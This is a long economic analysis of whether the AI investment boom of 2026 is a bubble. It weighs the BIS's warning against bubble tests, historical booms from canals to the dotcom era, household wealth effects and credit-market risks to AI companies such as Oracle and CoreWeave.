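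The shortage does less harm if it comes before the company has bought the chips. The company keeps its cash, and the industry has more time to learn how much capacity customers want. Suppliers and builders would still lose orders, and the US economy would lose some of the growth it has been getting from rising AI investment.

The BIS worries about the long contracts that companies sign during shortages, but each company may have good reason to sign. Suppose an hour of computing power costs $2 under a long contract and $3 at short notice. A lab that reserves the hour pays $2 whether or not it uses it, while a lab that waits pays $3 only if it needs the hour. Reserving is therefore cheaper on average when the chance of needing the hour is above two thirds. If a shortage raises the short-notice price to $6, that threshold falls to one third, so it can make sense for a lab to reserve capacity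 it will probably not use.

If many labs reserve computing capacity to guard against a shortage, cloud companies will build enough to meet those orders, but not all of the labs will need everything they have reserved. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* describes a related problem among chip buyers, who may order twice during a shortage and cancel later. Long cloud contracts are harder to cancel than chip orders, so the lab takes the loss on unused capacity unless it cannot pay, in which case the cloud company does too.

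Anthropic, for example, told investors that computing power under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than under its multi-year deals. It has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. That total excludes another estimated $150–175 billion in computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The $895 billion alone equals about 13 years of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

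The payments due soon look manageable. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion falls due within 12 months, roughly a year of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. If the other $825 billion were spread evenly over the following eight years, it would owe about $103 billion a year, about 50% more than its current annualized revenue, before staff and other costs. Anthropic's revenue has just grown twelvefold, so it could plausibly reach that level, but it would be in serious trouble if growth stopped soon.

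These commitments are also revenue that cloud companies and other suppliers expect, so investors should not add them to what Anthropic's customers will pay when estimating demand.

### Higher interest rates

Higher interest rates only slightly raise what data centres must earn to break even, because chips have to recover their cost quickly. If investors want a return of 12% instead of 10%, $1 trillion of data centres with a five-year life must earn $277 billion a year after running costs, only 5% more than at 10%.

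Share prices are much more sensitive to the return investors want because they depend on profits far in the future. Suppose a company pays out all its profit, which grows by 4% a year forever. If investors want a return of 8%, its shares are worth 25 times next year's profit. If they want 9%, the shares are worth 20 times that profit, a fall of 20%. A fall like that makes it harder for AI companies to raise money by selling shares, even if their customers are paying as much as before.

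Higher interest rates are no longer a remote possibility. In early December the US government was paying just over 5% to borrow for ten years. Traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise its rate by a quarter of a point the following week, according to CFi.CN's *OpenAI收入目标落空拖累AI芯片股重挫* (2026), even though US employment had fallen slightly in November. One quarter-point rise would probably not end the boom, but a longer series of increases could, especially if AI revenue fell short of expectations at the same time.

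### Testing for a bubble

Economists usually define a bubble as the part of a price that expected future profits cannot justify. People pay it only because they expect to sell to someone else for more. Suppose a share costs $100, of which $80 reflects future dividends and $20 is a bubble, and investors want a return of 10% a year. Dividends can provide the return on the $80, but the other $20 pays nothing, so it has to grow by 10% a year. After ten years the bubble is $52 and the share costs $132, although its dividends have not changed.

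The most common tests look for this accelerating growth. They fit an equation such as

x_t = μ + δx_{t−1} + u_t,

where x_t is the price (or its logarithm) at time t, μ is a constant and u_t is random noise. If δ equals 1, the price wanders at random. If δ is above 1, increases tend to lead to larger increases, which economists call explosive growth. Peter Phillips and colleagues developed widely used versions that repeat the test over many periods to date the start and end of a bubble.

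Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, argue that the older version of the test mistakes large price swings for bubbles. It flagged 11 of 12 large technology and chip companies for 2022–2026, while their own version, which allows for changing volatility, flagged six. They found no bubble in the Nasdaq index as a whole between 2020 and 2026, but they did find bubbles in Alphabet and the chip makers TSMC and Micron that began in autumn 2025 and were continuing when their data ended.

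These results are weaker than they look. The test has about a one-in-ten chance of a false alarm for each company, so it would probably flag at least one of the 12 even if there were no bubbles. Under a stricter standard, only Micron's estimate of δ is clearly above 1. The method also uses only prices, so a rapid improvement in expected profits can look like a bubble. It dates the end of a bubble in Nvidia to September 2024, yet Nvidia's shares were near a new high two months later.

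Chen, Chen and colleagues examine this last problem in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (2026). They simulated share prices that rose only because a new technology raised future dividends, and the standard test wrongly found a bubble in at least 93% of the samples. They then estimated how the Nasdaq moved with productivity, patents and investment in information technology between 2006 and 2019, and used that relationship to predict prices for 2020–2025. The index was on average about 17% below the prediction, and they found no explosive growth in the difference.

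However, this method is badly suited to assessing the BIS's warning because it treats investment as a reason for higher share prices. Chen and colleagues estimate that a 10% rise in information technology investment raises the predicted level of the Nasdaq by about 23%. If hyperscalers build too many data centres, the excess makes high share prices look more justified. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a boom can affect their measures of technology, and say their result does not rule out speculation.

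The same test offers little reassurance about AI because it gave little warning of the dotcom crash. It detected a bubble only from December 1999 to March 2000, the month the Nasdaq peaked, and that result disappeared when some of the assumptions changed.

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* proposes combining such tests with measures of hype and of whether the spending pays for itself, separately for each part of the industry. It concludes that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". This is a reasonable reading of other people's evidence, but the paper is a review and research plan that runs no tests of its own, so it should not count as a finding that parts of the industry are in bubbles.

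Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit funds charged AI companies an average of 6.2 percentage points over a benchmark rate, almost the same as the 6.1 points they charged other borrowers. The researchers argue that this conflicts with AI share prices, which imply exceptional profits, and that either lenders underestimate the risk or shareholders expect too much.

But both prices could be right. A lender earns only interest however well a company does, so it cares mainly about the chance of failure, while a shareholder gains more the better the company does. The comparison also involves different companies. The loans averaged $169 million and went to a broad group of AI, data and cloud businesses, whereas investors expect the most from a few giants such as Nvidia and Alphabet.

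## How earlier technology booms ended

The BIS gives four precedents for the AI boom: American canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification in the 1920s and the dotcom boom of the 1990s. It argues that in each case a real breakthrough attracted more money than commercial returns could justify, investment then fell, and the economy went into recession. Hernández de Cos was more cautious at the annual meeting, where he said boom-bust cycles "often accompany" technological breakthroughs.

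Many investors did lose money in all four booms. It is much less clear that falling investment caused the recessions.

### American canals

The BIS's source for the canal boom is *Canal Investment, 1815-1860* (Cranmer, 1960), which estimates that Americans built more than 4,000 miles of canals in those years for nearly $200 million. The spending came in three waves. The BIS uses the second, when annual spending rose from $3.5 million in 1835 to $14.3 million in 1840, then fell 93% to $1.0 million in 1843.

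State governments paid for almost 70% of this wave, largely with borrowed money. *The market for American state government bonds* (Kim and Wallis, 2005) reports that state debts rose from $81 million in 1835 to $198 million in 1841, and that foreigners, mainly in Britain, held about half. Some of the borrowed money went into railways and banks.

Indiana, Illinois and Michigan sold bonds on credit to investment banks. The states owed interest on the full amount from the start, but the banks paid for the bonds in instalments. In July 1839 one of these banks defaulted on its payments to Indiana, which soon had to cut back construction. Land values in these states had been rising for years, but they fell when the work stopped, and so did property tax revenue. By early 1843 eight states and the Territory of Florida had defaulted. Most later resumed payments, but Florida and Mississippi repudiated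 their bonds.

Builders also had to wait for their money. In a comment printed with Cranmer's paper, Harvey Segal calculated that New York, Pennsylvania and Ohio paid out $5.6 million in 1841 for $9.1 million of construction work.

Some canals were good investments. By 1836, New York's and Ohio's earned more than their running costs and interest, while Pennsylvania's lost heavily. Cranmer found that the most successful canals dated from the first wave, in the 1820s. New York's Erie Canal was so profitable that other states imitated it, often on worse routes.

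The canal bust probably contributed to a depression. *What Caused the Crisis of 1839?* attributes four years of deflation and depression to state borrowing and the collapse of construction projects. The historian Peter Temin instead blamed tighter credit from the Bank of England. But Kim and Wallis found that state bond prices moved in New York about two months before they moved in London, which suggests the trouble began in America. Temin also argued that the American crises of the time affected prices much more than output, so "recession" may overstate what happened.

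US states kept borrowing after the financial panic of 1837. Wallis, Sylla and Grinath (2004), in *Sovereign Debt and Repudiation*, found that most of the state debt in default in 1842 dated from after the panic.

### British railways

The railway boom was far larger. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, puts British railway investment at £4.8 million in 1843 and £43.9 million in 1847, or 7.3% of GDP. By 1852 it had fallen to £9.7 million.

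Nearly all the money for the railways came from private individuals, who paid a small deposit for each share and owed the rest in "calls" as construction went on. Share prices fell 64% between July 1845 and October 1849, but railway spending kept rising until 1847 because shareholders still owed their calls and finishing a half-built line seemed better than abandoning it.

Demand for railways grew quickly, but investment grew faster. Annual revenue rose from £4.5 million in 1843 to £15.0 million in 1852, while the capital invested rose from £67.5 million to £268.7 million. Annual revenue per £100 of capital therefore fell from £6.70 to £5.60, before running costs. AI investors could also be disappointed, even if AI revenue triples, if the capital invested grows faster still.

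The losses from Britain's Railway Mania fell mostly on the middle and upper classes. Charlotte Brontë owned railway shares that rose from an original price of £50 to £120, then fell to £20 by the end of 1849. She and her sisters were new to investing but may not have been typical. In *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, Campbell and Turner found very few naive investors in the records, and railway insiders did no better than other experienced investors. Campbell concludes that a bubble did not cause the rise and fall in railway shares.

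The timing does not fit the BIS's account well. Britain's financial panic came in autumn 1847, the year railway investment peaked. A depression followed in 1848, when investment was still higher than in 1846. Harvests had failed, and people at the time also blamed the railways for driving up interest rates. If they were right, the boom did damage by absorbing so much money while it was still going on.

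Between 1847 and 1850, railway investment fell by £30.8 million, or about 5% of 1847 GDP. Yet Odlyzko's table lists 1850 as a year of prosperity. The lines stayed in use, and by 1860 Britain had five times as many miles of railway as in 1843.

### Electrification in the 1920s

American utilities built power stations and transmission lines in the 1920s, and factories replaced steam power with electric motors. The share of homes with electricity rose from about a third to two thirds.

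Utilities raised money by selling bonds and shares to the public, often through holding companies that owned other companies' shares. If a utility with $100 million of assets borrowed half their value, its shares would be worth $50 million. A holding company could buy those shares, half with borrowed money, and a second holding company could buy the first one's $25 million of shares in the same way. The owners at the top would have put in $12.5 million, so a 12.5% fall in the value of the utility's assets would wipe out their investment. Samuel Insull's utility group, which had several such layers, collapsed in 1932, and hundreds of thousands of small shareholders lost money.

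US private fixed investment, which includes housing and all business equipment, fell by more than three quarters between 1929 and 1933, but few economists blame electrification for the Great Depression. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz blamed the Federal Reserve for letting banks fail and the money supply shrink by about a third, and others stress the gold standard. The electrification boom is therefore the weakest of the BIS's four precedents. The power stations remained useful, and factories kept getting more productive in the 1930s.

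### The dotcom boom

In the late 1990s, companies of all kinds bought computers and software, while telecom companies laid fibre-optic cable. Shareholders provided most of the money for internet start-ups. Telecom companies borrowed heavily, in some cases from their own suppliers.

The Nasdaq index fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and large telecom companies such as WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt. According to Odlyzko, the two biggest investment disasters were US long-distance fibre networks and European 3G mobile licences, which each cost around 100 billion dollars or euros. Governments received the licence money, so taxpayers benefited from the shareholders' losses. Much of the fibre lay unused for years before carrying broadband traffic cheaply.

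The dot-com boom matches the BIS's account best. Falling business investment was the main cause of the 2001 recession, although the Federal Reserve had also raised interest rates to 6.5%. But the recession was short and mild, and total US investment in information technology fell by only about 15%.

### What the BIS's graph compares

In Graph 11.C, the BIS plots investment in each boom as a multiple of its level in a low year before the boom. The lines for canals and AI include only canal spending and hyperscalers' capital spending, respectively. The railway line covers all British investment, the 1920s line all US private fixed investment, and the dotcom line all US spending on information technology equipment and software.

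The difference matters a great deal:

| Boom | Rise in spending on the technology | Rise in all investment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US canals, 1835–40 | 4.1 times | no estimate |
| British railways, 1843–47 | 9.1 times | 3.3 times |
| AI, 2023–26 | about 4.9 times | about 1.1 times |

The railway figures come from Odlyzko and are not adjusted for inflation, while the BIS series is. The AI figures compare the $720–740 billion that four hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026 with roughly $150 billion in 2023. US private fixed investment was about $5 trillion in 2023. The extra $580 billion would raise that total by about 12%, even if the companies spent all of it in the United States and nothing else changed.

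The BIS makes the AI boom look unusually steep by comparing a narrow measure of AI spending with broad measures for the railway boom and the 1920s. If we compare spending on the technology alone, the rise in AI spending falls between those for canals and railways. Three years after the low, canal spending had risen 3.5 times and railway spending about six times.

Some of the booms also look larger than they were because of the years chosen as their starting points. Britain was in a depression in early 1843 and the United States was in a severe one in 1921, so part of each rise was an ordinary recovery. Canal spending had already reached $7.8 million in 1828, and its 1840 peak was less than twice that.

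The graph shows that investment can multiply within a few years and then collapse, but it includes no data on returns, so it cannot be used to judge whether AI spending has gone too far.

### How large is the AI boom?

Multiples also don't show how large a boom is relative to the economy. Canal spending in 1840 was about 1% of US output, while railway spending reached 7.3% of Britain's.

In their January Bulletin, Aldasoro and colleagues compared booms by the rise in investment as a share of GDP. The rise in AI investment, about 1% of GDP, was similar to that in the US shale oil boom and half that in the information technology boom of the 1990s. Japan's commercial property boom of the 1980s and Australia's mining boom, which ended in 2012, were more than five times as large as the AI boom. Aldasoro and colleagues called the risks to the economy and financial stability "moderate", a milder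 judgement than the BIS's in June.

The spending figures behind that ranking are now out of date. The Bulletin cited forecasts that annual US data centre spending would grow by $100–225 billion over five years. Amazon and Alphabet alone plan to spend about $200 billion more in 2026 than in 2025, though not all of it in the United States or on data centres.

The four hyperscalers' spending has risen by $580 billion since 2023, which equals about 1.8% of US GDP. If a quarter of that increase went abroad, the rise within the US would be about 1.4%. The one-quarter share is an assumption, because the companies do not report the split in a comparable way. On these figures, the AI boom is probably larger than the shale boom and approaching the size of the 1990s boom. If the four companies spend $1 trillion in 2027, AI would roughly match the 1990s boom, before counting other companies and leased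 data centres. It would still be much smaller than the Japanese and Australian booms.

Aldasoro and colleagues found that GDP growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average after earlier booms ended. That average covers only six booms and compares the year after each boom with average growth during it. Booms tend to happen when the economy is doing well, so some slowdown is to be expected. The researchers also found little evidence that the booms raised growth over the following five years, even when new technology had driven them.

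The dotcom boom was one of the smaller booms, but it was followed by the biggest slowdown. Australia's mining boom was several times larger and ended without a recession, so size alone is a poor guide to the damage a boom's end will cause. AI's move up the size ranking is probably less worrying than its growing reliance on debt and the high share prices that accompany it.

### Booms that ended differently

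The four booms the BIS chose are famous partly because they ended badly. Charles Kindleberger's *Manias, Panics, and Crashes*, a standard history, deliberately leaves out booms that did not lead to a serious crisis. The BIS's list would be the same if 20 technology booms had occurred and only these four had ended in recession, so it can't show how often such booms end that way.

The shale boom, which new drilling techniques made possible, ended without a US recession. Oil prices collapsed after mid-2014, investment in drilling fell by more than half, and over 100 North American producers went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. The US economy slowed but kept growing, partly because cheaper fuel left consumers with more money for other things. An AI bust would probably make memory chips and computing power cheaper too, but households spend much less on these than on fuel.

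Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, describes a boom that paid off for its investors. In the mid-1830s, a decade before the railway mania, British investors committed more than 8% of GDP to railways, and overruns eventually doubled the cost. Share prices crashed, and Britain went through several financial crises and a deep depression while construction continued. In January 1840, most of the large railway companies he examined were worth less than shareholders had paid in. But by 1844, railways were earning about 5% on shareholders' money, while government bonds paid 3%.

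This success encouraged investors to put far too much money into railways in the 1840s, much as the Erie Canal had encouraged other states to build canals. The nearest parallel for AI may be the cloud data centres of the 2010s, which made the hyperscalers very profitable.

Odlyzko has also studied a third British railway mania, in the 1860s. It involved about as much capital as the one in the 1840s, but historians have written very little about it. An accurate count of how often booms end badly would have to include little-known booms like this one.

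The investors of the 1830s succeeded partly because railways last a long time. Someone who bought one £50 share in the London and South Western Railway and took up every later offer of new shares would have paid £95.50 by the end of 1843. For most of the first two and a half years the investment was worth less than it had cost, but after eight and a half years it was worth £172. Owners of AI data centres would probably have to replace many of their servers if they waited that long for demand to catch up.

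## How a fall in share prices would reach households

Anyone with a pension in an index fund today probably owns shares in AI companies, whereas most of the people who lost money in the Railway Mania had chosen to buy railway shares. In March 2026 the 30 largest companies in the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, made up 56% of its value, and several of them are central to AI.

### What share prices assume about profits

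A share is worth the dividends that investors expect it to pay, discounted because they have to wait for them and may not get them. The BIS ran this calculation backwards. It took share prices on 26 March 2026 and worked out how fast earnings would have to grow to justify them. Its method comes from an equation that John Campbell and Robert Shiller published in 1988, which in simplified form is

p − d = c + Σ ρʲ(gⱼ − rⱼ).

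Here p and d are the logarithms of the share price and the dividend, gⱼ is expected dividend growth in future year j, and rⱼ is the return investors require that year. The constant ρ is slightly below 1, so distant years count for less, and c is another constant. The BIS assumes that dividends grow in line with earnings in the long run, so the result is also a growth rate for earnings per share.

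It did this for the 30 largest stocks in each of three markets (the United States, Europe and Japan) and compared the results with each company's median earnings growth since 2003. Share prices implied growth well above recent historical benchmarks. The BIS doubts that the largest companies can keep growing so quickly as they take up more of their markets. A company that already has half of its market, for example, can at most double its sales unless the market itself expands.

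A small cut in expected growth can lower a share price a lot. The following example assumes that a company has just earned $1 per share and pays out all its profit. Its profit grows quickly for ten years and by 4% a year after that, and investors require a return of 9%.

| Growth over the first ten years | Profit per share in year ten | Share price today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% a year | $6.19 | $72 |
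| 15% a year | $4.05 | $49 |
| 10% a year | $2.59 | $33 |

If investors lower their forecast from 20% to 15%, the price falls by almost a third, even though they still expect profit to quadruple.

A high share price can reflect high expected growth or a low required return, and the calculation cannot separate the two because only the difference between g and r affects the price. If investors in the example required 8% instead of 9%, a price of $72 would imply growth of about 17%, not 20%. The BIS does not state which required return it used. It also chose the largest companies, which are large partly because investors expect a lot from them, so a random sample would probably show lower implied growth. But it chose companies this way in all three markets, and US stocks still often traded at large premiums to their peers.

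### Do investors get less for taking risks?

The BIS sees a second sign of complacency in lower Sharpe ratios. The Sharpe ratio is an investment's return above the safe interest rate, divided by the investment's volatility. If shares return 10%, safe bills return 4% and volatility is 15%, the ratio is 0.4. The BIS calculated monthly ratios for a portfolio holding equal amounts of the 30 largest US stocks. They were generally lower between January 2021 and January 2026 than between January 2014 and December 2019. The BIS interprets this as "reduced compensation for risk-bearing".

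Past returns are a poor measure of the reward for risk, and can even rise when it falls. A share that pays $5 a year forever costs $50 if investors require a 10% return. If they become complacent and require only 8%, the price rises to $62.50, and the owner earns 35% that year, counting the dividend. A falling reward for risk therefore first produces unusually high returns. Lower returns come only afterwards, so the BIS's interpretation works if most of the change happened before 2021.

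Another explanation for the lower ratios is that the later period includes 2022, when inflation and interest rates rose sharply. US households' share holdings fell by $7.8 trillion in the second quarter alone, according to Federal Reserve data charted in *AI wealth effect* (Peck and Phillips, 2026). That fall lowered the average return, but investors who lost money in an interest rate shock had not necessarily been complacent.

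The samples are also short. With volatility of 15% a year, the average annual return over five years has a standard error of almost seven percentage points, so even a large difference between the two periods could be due to chance.

Current market prices are better evidence of complacency. Option prices reflect what investors will pay now for protection against a fall. The BIS reports that the volatility implied by these prices had returned almost to its level before the Iran war, although the war's effects on inflation were still uncertain. But the BIS says that exuberance since the pandemic has been broad across sectors and countries, so AI may explain only part of it.

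### How much spending would fall

People tend to spend less when their wealth falls, which economists call the wealth effect. Some sell shares to pay for what they buy, so lower share prices leave them with less to spend. Others save more of their income when their retirement accounts shrink, or postpone buying a car.

US households held $74 trillion of shares at the end of June 2026, up from $63 trillion three months earlier, according to Federal Reserve data reported by Peck and Phillips. The total includes shares they own through mutual funds and some pension plans. A 20% fall would cost them $14.8 trillion.

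Estimates of how much less they would spend vary widely. Econbrowser's *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026), a blog post by the economist Menzie Chinn, cites research at the Federal Reserve that put the effect at 2.6 cents per dollar of wealth in 2019, down from 3.4 cents in 2000. Peck and Phillips cite the same research for a figure of about one cent, perhaps because they refer only to stock market wealth. Chinn puts annual consumption at about $22.5 trillion, which gives these results for a 20% fall:

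| Spending lost per dollar of wealth | Total, $ billion | Share of consumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 cent | 148 | 0.7% |
| 2.6 cents | 385 | 1.7% |
| 3.4 cents | 503 | 2.2% |

The middle estimate is about 1.2% of US GDP, slightly more than AI-related investment is thought to have added to growth in 2025. US output would fall by less because some of the lost spending would have gone on imports. Households would take a year or more to adjust fully, so a fall in share prices that reversed within weeks would have little effect.

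Growth in consumer spending can slow even if share prices only stop rising. Krishna Guha of the investment bank Evercore ISI told Axios that wealth effects were driving half of the growth in US consumption. This is plausible if households spend an extra 2.6 cents per dollar of added wealth, since the $11 trillion gain in the second quarter would eventually raise consumption by about 1.3%. If they spend only one cent, the same gain would add about 0.5%. Either way, the boost to growth ends once households have adjusted their spending, unless prices keep rising. Chinn similarly warns that a one-time drop in share prices would do much more damage if their upward trend ended too.

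### Would rich shareholders cut back?

The richest 1% of Americans own 51% of the country's stocks and mutual fund shares, and the poorer half own less than 1%. Someone with $50 million in shares can lose $10 million without changing how they live, while a retired couple with $500,000 may cancel a holiday after losing $100,000.

This is probably why the estimated effect has shrunk since 2000. If the top 1% cut their spending by one cent for each dollar they lose and everyone else cuts theirs by four cents (both invented figures), the average cut is 2.5 cents per dollar when the top 1% own 51% of shares. It would be 3.1 cents if they owned 30%.

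The BIS nevertheless expects households to cut spending more sharply than in the past because they have much more money in shares. It says the ratio of US households' share holdings to their income has more than doubled since 2010. Even if the spending cut for each dollar of lost share wealth had shrunk by a quarter over the same period, a given percentage fall in share prices would now reduce spending, relative to income, by at least 50% more than in 2010. But starting from 2010 makes the increase in holdings look larger, because share prices had not yet recovered from the 2008 crisis.

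The contrast with the dotcom boom is smaller. The BIS compares exposure at the end of 2025 with the end of 1998, more than a year before that boom peaked. Econbrowser compares it with 2000 and finds that shares have risen from 26% to 31% of household net worth. This increase of about a fifth would not quite offset the fall from 3.4 to 2.6 cents. But household wealth as a whole has grown faster than income since 2000, so the BIS is probably still right that a crash would reduce spending more than the dotcom crash did.

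Older households may be more sensitive to a fall in share prices than the average household. JPMorgan Chase found in data from more than 20 million bank accounts that the share of people taking more out of their investment accounts than they put in had doubled since 2019. Better-off people aged 65 and over led the increase. They are spending their gains, and many have no salary to fall back on.

Even those who own no shares could lose income if richer people spent less in shops and restaurants. Many lower earners were already struggling with falling real wages and high fuel prices.

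### Losses outside the United States

US shares account for about 64% of the MSCI Global index, which many investment funds around the world follow. If US shares fell 20% and all others stayed the same, the index would fall 12.8%. A saver in Germany with €10,000 in such a fund would lose €1,280, and more if the dollar also fell against the euro. The dollar often rises in a crisis, which would reduce the loss.

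Investors in most countries hold far more of their own country's shares than a global index would. US shares therefore make up less than 64% of what foreign investors own, and a fall confined to the United States would cost them less than if they held the index.

A fall in AI shares would spread beyond the United States. The December report that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets sent shares in SoftBank, a Japanese investor in OpenAI, from a gain of 15% to a loss of 7% within a day. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reports that Asian indexes had the world's sharpest losses that day because they depend more on AI. Hernández de Cos warned in Mumbai that windfall income from AI exports could also feed asset bubbles in some exporting countries.

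In an October 2025 article for The Economist, Gita Gopinath, formerly the second-ranking official at the International Monetary Fund, estimated that a crash like the dotcom one would cost US households more than $20 trillion and foreign investors more than $15 trillion. She expected US consumption growth to fall by 3.5 percentage points, which implies that households would spend about 3.5 cents less for each dollar lost. That figure is close to the estimate for 2000 and well above the more recent ones.

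Her estimate of the wealth loss may now be too low, because share prices have risen since she wrote. The S&P 500 fell 49% between March 2000 and October 2002. The same fall from the June 2026 level would cost US households about $36 trillion. If they cut annual spending by 2.6 cents for each dollar lost, they would spend $940 billion a year less, or about 4% of consumption.

US consumer spending kept growing through the 2001 recession that followed the dot-com bust. It was helped by tax cuts, rising house prices and the Federal Reserve, which cut its interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% within a year. The Fed could not easily repeat those rate cuts while inflation is high.

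### The sell-offs of autumn 2026

Share prices kept rising for several months after the BIS's warning. The S&P 500 gained 2% in the third quarter, though oil and gas companies were crucial to that gain, and it reached a record in October. AI shares then fell sharply several times:

| Date | S&P 500 | Nasdaq | Background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 October | −1.2% | −2.6% | AI shares fell around the world |
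| 5 November | −4.4% | −5.5% | Voters backed limits on data centres |
| 19 November | −2.0% | −2.3% | Fears that the AI boom was over |
| 4 December | −1.5% | −2.4% | OpenAI's missed targets and Nvidia's delayed filing |

The fall on 5 November was the S&P 500's largest since the tariff announcement of April 2025. *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns* (Compton, 2026) attributes it to the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections and their possible effects on data centre construction. Limits on construction would hurt suppliers such as AMD and Nvidia most. According to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026), AMD's shares fell 17.3% and Nvidia's 9.3%, while those of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet fell only 2–4%.

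ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026) reports that the loss on 19 November was the sixth in a row and that more than 90% of the companies in the S&P 500 fell. Anthropic's shares made a successful debut the same day, so investors had not lost interest in AI altogether. The following week was the market's best in more than a year, according to KSL's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026).

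The fall on 4 December was narrower. An hour before the close, more stocks in the S&P 500 had risen than fallen, even though the index was down 1.5%. The index ended the day about 7% below its October record but almost 7% above where it started the year. The Nasdaq was about 12% below its record.

If their holdings moved in line with the S&P 500, households lost roughly $5 trillion between the October record and 4 December. That would eventually reduce consumption by 0.2–0.6%, depending on whether households spend one cent or 2.6 cents less for each dollar lost. An effect this small would be hard to detect so soon, and there is little sign of it yet. Consumer sentiment was still improving in the University of Michigan's preliminary December survey. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, but unemployment fell to 4%, and one weak month of hiring could have many causes.

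Government bonds have softened the losses for people who own them alongside shares. The yield on ten-year US Treasury bonds fell on 5 November and 4 December, which raised the bonds' prices.

Some AI companies have done much worse than the indexes. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that Oracle closed on 4 December at its lowest price in more than three years. The neocloud CoreWeave was down 12% that afternoon. Both companies depend heavily on borrowed money, and lenders usually charge more when a borrower's share price falls.

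## How losses could spread through credit markets

Oracle and CoreWeave already pay more to borrow, but the BIS is more worried that lenders could start refusing companies that have nothing to do with AI. It says the trouble would start with the hyperscalers' suppliers and builders.

### From cancelled orders to missed payments

When a hyperscaler cuts capital spending, it keeps the cash and its own debts become safer, but its suppliers lose the same amount in sales. If the four largest spenders cut their planned 2026 capital spending by a fifth, suppliers would lose about $146 billion a year in sales. Nvidia could absorb its share of the loss, but many engineering and construction contractors could not.

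Contractors are vulnerable because they keep so little of what customers pay them. A contractor with revenue of $1 billion a year might spend $800 million on materials and subcontractors, which it can cut when orders fall. It might spend another $140 million on permanent staff, equipment and offices, which it can't cut quickly, and $30 million on interest. If its orders fall by 15%, it earns just enough to pay the interest. If they fall by 30%, it has nothing left to pay the interest and must use its savings or miss a payment. Its subcontractors and suppliers, which may have debts of their own, then lose $240 million of business.

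The BIS does not say how much contractors owe. Its graph of borrowing covers 43 companies, combining contractors with neoclouds and makers of power, network and cooling equipment. Neoclouds borrow so heavily that the total may reveal little about contractors' debt. Some suppliers would have time to adjust to a bust, such as makers of gas turbines, which have orders booked years ahead.

### Why lower share prices make debt riskier

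A company worth 100 that owes 60 has a cushion of 40, so it could lose 40% of its value and still cover its debts. If its value falls to 70, the cushion shrinks to 10, and a further loss of about 14% would use it up.

The economist Robert Merton turned this idea into a formula in 1974. In a simplified version, the chance that a company worth V will be worth less than its debt D a year from now is

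Φ((ln(D/V) + σ²/2)/σ),

where σ is the volatility of the company's value and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With volatility of 20% and no expected growth, the results are:

| Value of the company | Fall in its share price | Chance of falling below a debt of 60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | none | 0.7% |
| 92 | 20% | 2.1% |
| 70 | 75% | 25% |

For a company that owes only 20, the chance is practically zero in all three cases. A fall in company values therefore affects lenders to heavily indebted companies far more than lenders to safe ones.

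The BIS finds that credit spreads on US corporate bonds tended to rise in months when the S&P 500 fell, using data from January 1997 to May 2026. The link was stronger for high-yield bonds, issued by companies with low credit ratings, than for investment-grade bonds, issued by safer companies.

This correlation does not establish that falling share prices cause lenders to pull back, because a recession can push down both shares and bonds by lowering profits and making default more likely. If shares fell only because investors had overestimated AI's profits, a supermarket chain would be just as able to pay its debts as before. Its lenders would have reason to worry only if its customers spent less or its own funding became scarce.

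### What lenders charge AI companies now

The rise in AI firms' credit spreads that the BIS reported in June was small. The BIS's graph shows the average price of credit default swaps for 14 investment-grade AI firms, on a scale that runs only from 0.2 percentage points below the January 2025 level to 0.2 points above it. The average excludes SoftBank and CoreWeave, two of the riskiest large borrowers.

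Oracle's CDS price has nearly doubled since the summer:

| 2026 | Yearly cost of insuring $100 of Oracle's debt | Implied chance of default within five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-July | $1.98 | 15% |
| Mid-October | $2.88 | 21% |
| 25 November | $3.56 | 26% |
| 4 December | $3.85 | 27% |

The July price was a record at the time, just above a peak in March. It comes from 赵's Wallstreetcn article *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*. The later prices come from Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* (2026), 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换（CDS）上涨17个基点至356个基点的历史高位* (2026) and BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*.

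The last column assumes that lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, the usual convention. The column probably overstates the real danger, because sellers of CDSs want to be paid for taking the risk as well as for the losses they expect. Banks that finance Oracle's data centres may also buy the contracts as protection, which raises the price. But Oracle's bond yields also suggest that investors see a high risk. BriefTea reports that bonds due in 2031 yielded 8.47% on 4 December, more than three percentage points above ten-year US government bonds.

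In October, insuring $100 of SoftBank's debt cost $4.24 a year, and insuring $100 of CoreWeave's cost more than $10. CoreWeave's bonds due in 2032 traded at 77 cents on the dollar. At a hypothetical interest rate of 9%, a buyer of those bonds would earn about 15% a year, and CoreWeave would have to offer a similar return to sell new ones. CoreWeave owes nearly $50 billion, so each extra percentage point of interest would eventually cost it about $500 million a year.

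Reuters reports that CDS prices for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia also reached records in October, but were much lower than Oracle's. Lenders were therefore still distinguishing between AI companies based on their finances, which they would stop doing in a credit freeze.

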